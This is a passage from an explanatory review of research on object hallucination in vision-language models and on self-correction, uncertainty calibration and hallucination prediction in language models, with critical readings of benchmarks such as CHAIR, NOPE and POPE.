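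Caption generation had by far the largest effect in the study, cutting the NoCaps rate by more than half with either dataset. Part of the benefit from Visual Genome may come from naming fewer objects, since the model named 0.24 fewer per NoCaps caption. For a photo of a printer with paper sticking out, the model without this training wrote about a pair of scissors on a piece of paper, while the model with it wrote "A large black machine," which is correct but not very informative. Naming fewer objects can't be the whole explanation, because the share of mentioned objects that were absent from the picture also fell, from 24.2% to 9.0%.

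### ObjMLM

The group's method, object-masked language modelling (ObjMLM), adds a fill-in-the-blank task. A program replaces every listed object in a caption with a blank, and the model has to restore the missing words. "A dog lies on a sofa" becomes "A ___ lies on a ___". Little in the remaining text identifies the animal, so the model has to use the image. Ordinary masking hides 15% of the tokens at random, including many that the model can guess from the neighbouring words.

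With CC3M, ObjMLM reduced CHAIRs on COCO from 10.9% to 9.0%. The study's headline figure of 17.4% is the relative reduction. The absolute reduction is 1.9 points, or about 95 of the 5,000 test captions. On NoCaps, the relative reduction was about 10%. With Visual Genome, the COCO rate was already lower and fell by about 6%, from 9.8% to 9.2%. Ordinary masking reduced the rate by only 1.7% with CC3M, so the choice of words to hide seems to matter.

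ObjMLM takes the object words it masks from the COCO and NoCaps object lists, which CHAIR also uses to find hallucinations, so the model gets extra training on the words that the metric counts. The model may have learned to check objects in general, or it may have improved mainly on the listed ones. CHAIR scores can't distinguish between these possibilities because they don't count invented objects outside the lists. A fairer test would mask one set of objects in training and count a different set in evaluation.

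### NOPE: questions whose right answer is "none"

CHAIR needs a suitable object list for each dataset and works only on captions. In *Negative Object Presence Evaluation (NOPE) to Measure Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2023), Lovenia, Dai and colleagues, also from HKUST, instead asked models questions about objects that are not in the image, where the right answer is a word such as "none", "nobody" or "nowhere". Only about 0.4% of the questions in existing datasets had such an answer, so they used ChatGPT to write more.

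In their first method, they gave ChatGPT a caption and the answer "none" and asked it for a fitting question. Human annotators accepted only about half of the questions. Some questions were about objects the caption mentioned, and others named no object, such as "What is not included in this image?"

The second method split the task into steps. ChatGPT first listed objects that might fit the scene but were missing from the caption and the image's labels. For a table laid with bowls, it might list a spoon. A program then put each object into a human-written question template, and ChatGPT reworded the result, perhaps as "Where is the spoon in the picture?" The annotators judged 150 questions from each method and accepted about 92% of those from the second. Lovenia and colleagues used this method to generate 29,500 questions for NOPE.

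They tested ten models, including InstructBLIP, which Dai had helped develop, on 14,773 NOPE questions and 3,210 similar ones from older datasets. GIT did best overall, answering 9.5% correctly. InstructBLIP had the best score on the NOPE questions alone, 5.1%. The ten models answered between 14% and 41% of ordinary questions correctly.

The scoring explains part of this failure. An answer had to match the reference word exactly, so "nothing" was marked wrong if the reference was "none". GIT's score rose to 17.9% when any negative word counted as correct. Lovenia and colleagues acknowledge that even this looser rule gives no credit for "There is no spoon in the picture". The scores therefore overstate how often the models hallucinated, by an unknown amount.

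The rest of the failure probably comes from the questions and the training data. "Where is the spoon?" implies that there is a spoon, and a model trained on existing question sets would rarely have seen "nowhere" as an answer. The fine-tuned models did worst on questions about colours, objects and locations. They also did worse when the missing object was closely related to the scene, which fits the idea that they rely on which objects usually appear together. Strict scoring is less likely to explain that difference, because it applied to both related and unrelated objects.

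### POPE and its corrections

POPE, which another group released in 2023, avoids the problem of matching answers by asking only yes/no questions. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, describe it as a standard benchmark for object hallucination. The usual version has 500 COCO images and asks six questions about each, such as "Is there a spoon in the image?" Three of the questions are about objects listed in the image's annotations, and three are about objects that aren't listed. POPE has three variants, which differ in how the unlisted objects are chosen. They are random in the first and common across the dataset in the second. In the third, called "adversarial", they are objects that often appear in other images alongside the listed ones.

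POPE depends on COCO's labels, some of which are wrong. Neuhaus and Hein had two people relabel the images. Of the questions whose official answer was "yes", 9.3% had the wrong label and 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of those whose official answer was "no". The original annotators had, for example, labelled a scooter as a motorcycle and missed people in the background. Other questions were ambiguous because the answer depended on a definition, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

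The corrections moved InternVL2.5-26B from first to tenth of seventeen models on the benchmark's main score, and InternVL2.5-78B from twelfth to second. The wrong "yes" labels had favored models that often answer "yes", and InternVL2.5-26B did so on 54% of questions, compared with 44% for InternVL2.5-78B. *Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate* (2024) had already proposed a corrected version. Some newer studies, including *Mask What Matters* (Chen, Liu and Qiu, 2026), use corrected labels. But correction does not make the test harder, and many models already get more than 90% of both the "yes" and the "no" questions right.

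A model may also answer correctly without relying much on the object itself. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) deleted 75% of the visual tokens (the vectors from the image encoder) at random, and the POPE accuracy of two models fell by only about 3%. This is weak evidence on its own, because each remaining token may contain information from other parts of the image, so they also edited the images. Qwen3-VL-32B correctly said that an object was present in 96% of cases with the original images, and still said so in 90% after they blacked out the object's exact shape. The outline remained visible, which may explain some of those answers. Blacking out a whole rectangle around the object lowered the figure to 74%. When they replaced the object with an unrelated one, the model still said the original object was present in 35% of cases, and the older LLaVA-1.5-7B did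 so in 63%.

Accuracy fell to nearly chance when Lan and colleagues removed the images entirely, so the models did use them. But a model can see a kitchen and correctly infer that there is a spoon without detecting the spoon itself, and POPE gives that answer full credit.

### CHAIR on long captions

CHAIR is also still widely used, but on much longer text than in 2022. Researchers typically ask a model to describe 500 COCO images in detail, with a limit of about 140 tokens per description, as in *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026). When Jo and colleagues raised the limit from 64 to 128 tokens, the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that mentioned an absent object rose from 25.2% to 56.2%. They used greedy decoding, so random sampling did not cause the errors.

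Several recent methods try to remove the influence of word patterns while the model writes. Visual contrastive decoding runs the model on the real image $v$ and on a damaged copy $v'$, then combines the two scores for each possible next token $y$:

$$\text{score}(y) = (1+\alpha)\,\text{logit}(y \mid v) - \alpha\,\text{logit}(y \mid v')$$

A logit is a token's score before the model converts scores to probabilities, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose "mouse" scores 3.0 with either image, while "mug" scores 2.8 with the real image and 1.0 with the damaged one. With $\alpha = 1$, "mouse" stays at 3.0 and "mug" rises to 4.6, so the model writes "mug".

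Jo and colleagues make a similar comparison in a single run, inside the model's attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. On LLaVA-1.5 with 128 tokens, their method cut the share of hallucinating captions from 56.2% to 21.0%, while visual contrastive decoding cut it only to 55.0%. A score that also rewards correctly named objects rose from 70.6 to 74.4, so the model was not simply mentioning fewer objects. These results support the explanation that word patterns cause much of the problem. The same method raised average accuracy by only 1.2 points on POPE, which uses yes/no questions. This suggests that such questions are a poor guide to hallucination in long captions.

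LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, and studies such as *Beyond Global Editing* (2026) still test mainly on models of that generation. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) also tested some newer models in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*. They asked for detailed captions of 5,000 COCO images and counted each object once per caption. CHAIR marked 25.1% of the objects in LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions as absent from the images, compared with 20.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 15.1% for Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model from 2026.

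These rates are higher than the 4.7% that Dai and colleagues measured for BLIP Large in 2022, but BLIP wrote short captions after fine-tuning on COCO, while the newer models could write up to 512 tokens. Hallucinated objects tend to appear late in a caption, so the higher rates do not show that models have become worse.

Long captions also expose a weakness in the CHAIR metric, which matches words without considering their context. If a caption describes an empty park as a good place for people to relax, CHAIR marks "people" as a hallucination. It also counted the colour orange as a fruit so often that Chen, Yang and colleagues excluded the word. Conversely, CHAIR misses an invented second person if the image already contains one.

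Chen, Yang and colleagues estimated the remaining noise by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the captions and remove words that did not refer to objects in the image. For Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma-4-E4B and one other model, it removed 10–15% of the words that CHAIR had counted as objects. If CHAIR had classed most of these words as hallucinations, the newer models' true hallucination rates could be far lower than reported. The study tested only small, open-weight models, and the researchers caution that frontier models may hallucinate at different rates.

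## Can a model detect and correct its own false answers?

The methods described so far change how a model learns or chooses its words. A model can also check and revise an answer after writing it. *Towards Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models via Self-Reflection* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tried this on medical questions, without letting the model look anything up.

They began by putting questions from five medical datasets to five models. ChatGPT, Vicuna and Alpaca-LoRA were general models, while developers had fine-tuned MedAlpaca and Robin-medical on medical text. From 250 answers, they identified three types of error:

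| Error type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fact inconsistency | The answer conflicts with established facts | Noonan syndrome, a genetic disorder, "is not inherited" (an affected parent passes it on to half of their children on average) |
| Query inconsistency | The answer is nonsense or unrelated to the question | Asked whether people in their eighties benefit from repeat heart surgery, a model wrote about vitamin C and smoking |
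| Tangentiality | The topic is right but the question goes unanswered | Asked whether the protein c-Kit is a possible target for treating an eye cancer, a model described the cancer but not c-Kit |

Ji and colleagues count fact inconsistency and query inconsistency as hallucination, but not tangentiality. Medical fine-tuning did not guarantee sensible answers. Robin-medical answered "Who can get eczema?" with a list of multiple-choice options, and the researchers dropped it from the later experiments.

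### One question, three loops

One test question from the PubMedQA dataset was whether the carbon dioxide in a very small newborn's breath is a good guide to the level in its blood. PubMedQA's questions come from research papers, and its reference answers come from the papers' conclusions. The reference answer to this question was yes, for breath readings between 30 and 50 mmHg. When prompted directly, Vicuna answered that the breath measurement "may not be a reliable indicator".

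In the self-reflection method, the model first writes a paragraph of background knowledge about the question. A program then scores the paragraph for factuality. If the score is below −1.0, the program prompts the model for a more factual version, with a note that the evidence for the text is weak. The appendix lists a limit of three rounds in nearly every case.

The model then answers the question from the background paragraph. CTRLEval, an automatic metric based on how well a language model can fill in blanks in a text, scores the answer's consistency with that paragraph. If the score is below −5.0, the model revises the answer, again for up to three rounds. This check may have caught few answers, because the four remaining models' direct answers already averaged between −3.3 and −1.7 on CTRLEval across the datasets.

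Finally, the program turns the question and the answer into vectors and measures their similarity. If the similarity is below 0.8, the program restarts the whole process, at most three times. Ji and colleagues call this an entailment check, but similar vectors mostly indicate that two texts share a subject. The false statement about Noonan syndrome would probably pass the check as an answer to "Is Noonan syndrome inherited?"

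After this process, Vicuna wrote that the two carbon dioxide measurements were positively correlated and "likely to be reliable indicators of each other". This is closer to the reference but omits the range within which the finding held.

### Likely is not the same as true

The method depends heavily on the factuality score, which is a log-probability:

$$F_s(k \mid D,Q) = \sum_{t=1}^{m} \log P(k_t \mid k_{<t},\, T(D,Q))$$

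Here $k$ is the background paragraph, $m$ is its length in tokens, $Q$ is the question and $D$ is a set of one to three worked examples. $T$ is an instruction to provide factual knowledge that mentions verifiability, objectivity and reliable sources. The scorer calculates how probable the paragraph's exact text would be as a response to a request for facts, but does not judge whether the paragraph is true.

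Scores closer to zero are better. A token with a probability of 0.5 contributes −0.69. The formula adds these values, so 100 such tokens would score −69. A threshold of −1.0 therefore makes sense only if the program averages over tokens, in which case it would correspond to a typical token probability of about 0.37.

A model that has learned a common medical myth will assign it a high probability and therefore a good score. A true statement about a rare gene may score badly because the gene's name is unusual. Vague statements such as "genetic disorders can affect many parts of the body" also have an advantage because they are easy to predict, even though they are useless. When a paragraph fails, the feedback does not identify the mistake, so the model may just restate a false claim in more familiar language.

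Ji and colleagues do not say which model calculates the probabilities. If the model that wrote the paragraph also calculates them, the same gaps in knowledge affect both the writing and the checking. Using a different model would mean that the method is not purely self-reflection.

### What improved, and by how much?

The main automatic measure was MedNLI, which uses an entailment model trained on biomedical text. Each answer gets 1 if it agrees with the reference, 0 if the relation is neutral and −1 if it contradicts the reference. Crowd workers also rated a sample of answers. These are the results on PubMedQA:

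| Measure | Vicuna, direct | Vicuna, with loops | ChatGPT, direct | ChatGPT, with loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average MedNLI score (higher is better) | 0.468 | 0.638 | 0.585 | 0.682 |
| Fact-inconsistent sentences | 8.69% | 7.38% | 8.06% | 6.33% |
| Tangential answers | 6.04% | 2.00% | 18.00% | 17.33% |
| Query-inconsistent answers | 0.67% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The MedNLI score rose for all four models on all five datasets, but the human ratings improved much less. For Vicuna, three people rated each of 50 direct answers and 50 revised ones. The share of false sentences fell by 1.3 percentage points, which could easily be chance in a sample that small. ChatGPT's improvement in tangentiality amounts to about one rating.

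An answer that changes from "unclear" to the reference's "yes" gains a full point on MedNLI, even if its supporting sentences are no more accurate. For example, when asked whether shape analysis of scans can distinguish a loose clot in the carotid artery from plaque, ChatGPT first replied that it could find no evidence. After the loops, it replaced this doubt with a confident yes, as in the newborn example, and mentioned promising results from machine-learning algorithms. The reference answer was also yes, but it concerned five measurements of shape and did not mention machine learning.

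CTRLEval scores also improved on PubMedQA, but this is weak evidence because the loops use the same metric to determine when the model must revise. The MedNLI gains are stronger evidence because the loops don't use MedNLI.

Ji and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which mattered:

| Version, tested on PubMedQA | Vicuna, MedNLI | ChatGPT, MedNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.468 | 0.585 |
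| Background knowledge first, no refinement | 0.452 | 0.518 |
| Refinement, without naming the fault | 0.494 | 0.552 |
| Refinement, naming the fault but not the score | 0.632 | 0.671 |
| Full method | 0.638 | 0.682 |

Models scored lower when they wrote background knowledge without refining it than when they answered directly. A mistake in the background can carry over into the answer. ChatGPT was a partial exception, because its score rose when MedNLI judged each sentence separately. Most of the gain from refinement came from telling the model what to improve, such as factuality or consistency. A general request to "refine" the text helped Vicuna slightly, but ChatGPT still scored lower than when it answered directly. Giving the model the exact score added very little.

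### Later tests of self-correction in medicine

Zhan, Cui and Zhang (April 2026) found no steady gain from self-correction when the model decided whether to revise. In *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?*, they gave multiple-choice questions to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Each model reasoned step by step and chose an option. It then received a prompt to act as a critical reviewer, and either approved its answer or wrote a new one, for up to ten steps.

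| Dataset | Questions | GPT-4o, before and after | GPT-4o-mini, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US licensing exams) | 1,273 | 87.8% → 88.8% | 74.8% → 76.0% |
| HeadQA (Spanish specialist exams) | 244 | 91.4% → 90.6% | 79.1% → 79.1% |
| PubMedQA | 500 | 70.8% → 69.0% | 71.6% → 69.6% |

These changes are small. GPT-4o's loss on HeadQA amounts to two questions. Allowing more steps did not help much either, partly because the models seldom used them. GPT-4o approved over 85% of its first answers on every dataset. On PubMedQA, 29% of its first answers were wrong, so it must have approved nearly half of the wrong ones, if not more.

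Zhan and colleagues' set-up differs from the 2023 one in ways that could explain their weaker result. In the earlier method, a numerical score triggered each revision, even if the model had not identified an error. Zhan and colleagues also compared reflection with step-by-step reasoning, which is a stronger baseline than a direct answer, and measured only whether the chosen option was correct. A free-text answer can become better supported without changing its conclusion. Still, their results make it hard to credit the 2023 gains to reflection alone.

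Yang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Med-REFL*, argue that reflection works better in mathematics and programming because calculators and compilers can check each step cheaply, whereas checking medical reasoning usually takes an expert. Their method therefore uses exam questions with known answers to teach reflection during training. A model generates a tree of possible reasoning steps, and each step $s$ gets a value:

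$$v(s) = \frac{N_{\text{correct}} - N_{\text{incorrect}}}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of paths that continue from that step. If six of eight paths reach the right answer, the value is 0.5. These values help to select pairs of reflections in which one recovers from an error and the other leads to a new one. Training then teaches the model to prefer the one that recovers.

This raised the accuracy of HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a medical reasoning model, from 69.6% to 73.7% on MedQA. Gains on PubMedQA were smaller, and one of the seven models tested lost 0.3 points there.

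Yang and colleagues then took questions that the models had answered wrongly and added "Wait! I need to carefully rethink my earlier thought." Before the training, HuatuoGPT-o1 changed its answer in 9.5% of cases, and 12.7% of the changed answers were right. After it, those figures were 14.2% and 21.5%, so the share of errors fixed by rethinking rose from about 1.2% to 3.1%. If this test has five options, like the main MedQA test, a random switch from a wrong option would be right 25% of the time, although these questions had already proved hard for the model.

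In *MedReflect*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples that contain a mistake, a question about it, an answer to that question and a correction. Training on 2,000 examples raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MedQA from 57.0% to 75.5%. Training on the same material without the reflective question and answer raised it only to 57.3%, so the reflection seems to matter. The gain was smaller for Llama-3.1-8B, from 58.7% to 64.9%.

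Huang and colleagues report that reflection training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on PubMedQA from 55.6% to 75.3%. But Yang and colleagues measured 74.1% for the same model without reflection training, so most of that gain may come from a low baseline. The method also makes answers longer and slower to produce.

### Predicting a hallucination before the answer

A model's assessment of its own answer is evidently a poor guide to whether the answer is right. In *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead used the model's internal states, the numbers it computes at each layer while processing a text. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, on the internal state of Llama 2 7B at the last token of a query. Before the model generates an answer, the probe predicts whether it will hallucinate.

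The probe's accuracy averaged 84.32% across 15 kinds of task, including question answering, summarisation and translation. Asking the model whether it could answer accurately was nearly useless because it almost always said yes. The probe took 0.05 seconds per query, compared with 3.37 seconds to generate a response of up to 50 tokens. A system could use the probe's warnings to decide when to look something up.

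The probe's headline accuracy is probably too high, because the labels favour clear cases. Ji and colleagues labelled each response with three automatic measures: an entailment model, word overlap with the reference, and a metric that compares texts using questions about them. A response counted as good only if the entailment model found support for it and both other scores were above their medians. It counted as hallucinated only if the model found no support and both scores were below their medians. Responses with mixed results were left out of the data. For example, a correct answer in unusual words might pass the entailment test but have little overlap with the reference. Everyday use includes many such cases. People did not check the labels, so the probe may partly have learned to predict the metrics' mistakes.

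The probe also transferred poorly between tasks. After training on question answering, it was 73.3% accurate on unfamiliar question-answering datasets but 65.1% on translation. A probe trained on translation was only 37.5% accurate on question answering, worse than a coin toss. These results are not evidence of a single hallucination signal that works across tasks.

It is also unclear how far the probe detects the model's awareness of its own limits, as the paper suggests it does. When the researchers used the internal states of a different model, Mistral 7B, to predict Llama 2's hallucinations, accuracy on question answering fell only from 82.6% to 81.0%. In the three other tasks compared, it fell by 1.7 to 3.8 points. Much of the signal may therefore reflect how hard the query is for models of this kind.

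### Matching the words to the uncertainty

A warning that an answer may be false is of little use to readers unless it changes the answer they see. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to make models express doubt when they are likely to be wrong. Their study with Meta, *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty.

Semantic uncertainty is how much the meaning of a model's answer varies when it answers the same question repeatedly. The researchers sampled ten answers, grouped those with the same meaning and calculated the entropy:

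$$H = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\log p(c)$$

where $p(c)$ is the probability of group $c$. Ten matching answers give 0, and ten different ones give about 2.30. Llama 3.1 8B reached 2.30 when asked for the famous piece in Rimsky-Korsakov's opera about Tsar Sultan. Only one of the ten answers gave "Flight of the Bumblebee".

Verbal uncertainty is how much doubt an answer's wording conveys, as judged by another language model. "Bournemouth" conveys less than "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth". Semantic and verbal uncertainty often differ. For Llama 3.1 8B, their average correlation over three sets of trivia and factual questions was only 0.34. The method targets confident hallucinations with high semantic but low verbal uncertainty. It can miss an error that the model repeats. When asked for a third divided by a half, the model kept treating "a third" as 3 and answering 6, so its semantic uncertainty was zero.

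To control the wording, Ji and colleagues averaged the internal states for questions that drew doubtful answers and subtracted the average for questions that drew confident ones. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction $r$. During generation, they add a multiple of it to the internal state $h$ in the middle and later layers:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha r$$

Adding more of this direction makes the model express more doubt, and subtracting it makes the model sound more certain. The strength $\alpha$ depends on how far the semantic uncertainty exceeds the verbal uncertainty, up to a fixed limit. In one demonstration, the model correctly named the Harlem as the third river around Manhattan. At a strength of 0.14 it said it was uncertain but still named the river, and at 1.4 it said it could not verify the name.

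The study counts a wrong answer as a confident hallucination if it conveys little doubt. Steering reduced the rate by about 30% on average across four models:

| Model | Confident hallucinations | All hallucinations | Refusals | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4% → 22.3% | 32.4% → 25.7% | 19.1% → 27.9% | 48.5% → 46.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9% → 29.1% | 46.9% → 35.4% | 7.8% → 21.2% | 45.3% → 43.4% |
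| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1% → 34.6% | 48.1% → 43.1% | 16.2% → 22.1% | 35.7% → 34.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7% → 23.5% | 29.7% → 27.0% | 6.1% → 10.1% | 64.1% → 62.9% |

For Llama 3.1 8B, confident hallucinations fell by 10.1 points. About two-thirds of that drop came from fewer wrong answers, and the rest from the model expressing doubt in answers that were still wrong. Refusals rose by 8.8 points, as wrong answers fell by 6.7 points and correct ones by 2.1. The model lost roughly one correct answer for every three wrong answers it avoided. Whether that is a good exchange depends on the use, and it may suit medical advice better than a trivia quiz.

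Some correct answers disappeared after steering because the measure of semantic uncertainty is noisy. When asked which horse won the 2013 Grand National, the model named Auroras Encore in all the published samples, but it added different details about the jockey and the race. Those differences raised the entropy to 1.83, and the steered model declined to name the winner.

Disturbing the internal states in a random direction also reduced confident hallucinations, though usually by less. On the TriviaQA question set, the rate for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 23.3% to 20.1% with random vectors and to 19.0% with the doubt direction, so most of the improvement did not depend on the direction. The direction mattered much more on NQ-Open, whose questions are based on Wikipedia. The rate there fell from 40.2% to 35.2% with random vectors and to 26.2% with the doubt direction.

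Sampling ten answers to every question takes a lot of compute, so Ji and colleagues also tested probes that estimate both kinds of uncertainty from the question alone. Using these estimates lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average rate of confident hallucinations to about 26.8%. This reduction was a little over half as large as the full method's.
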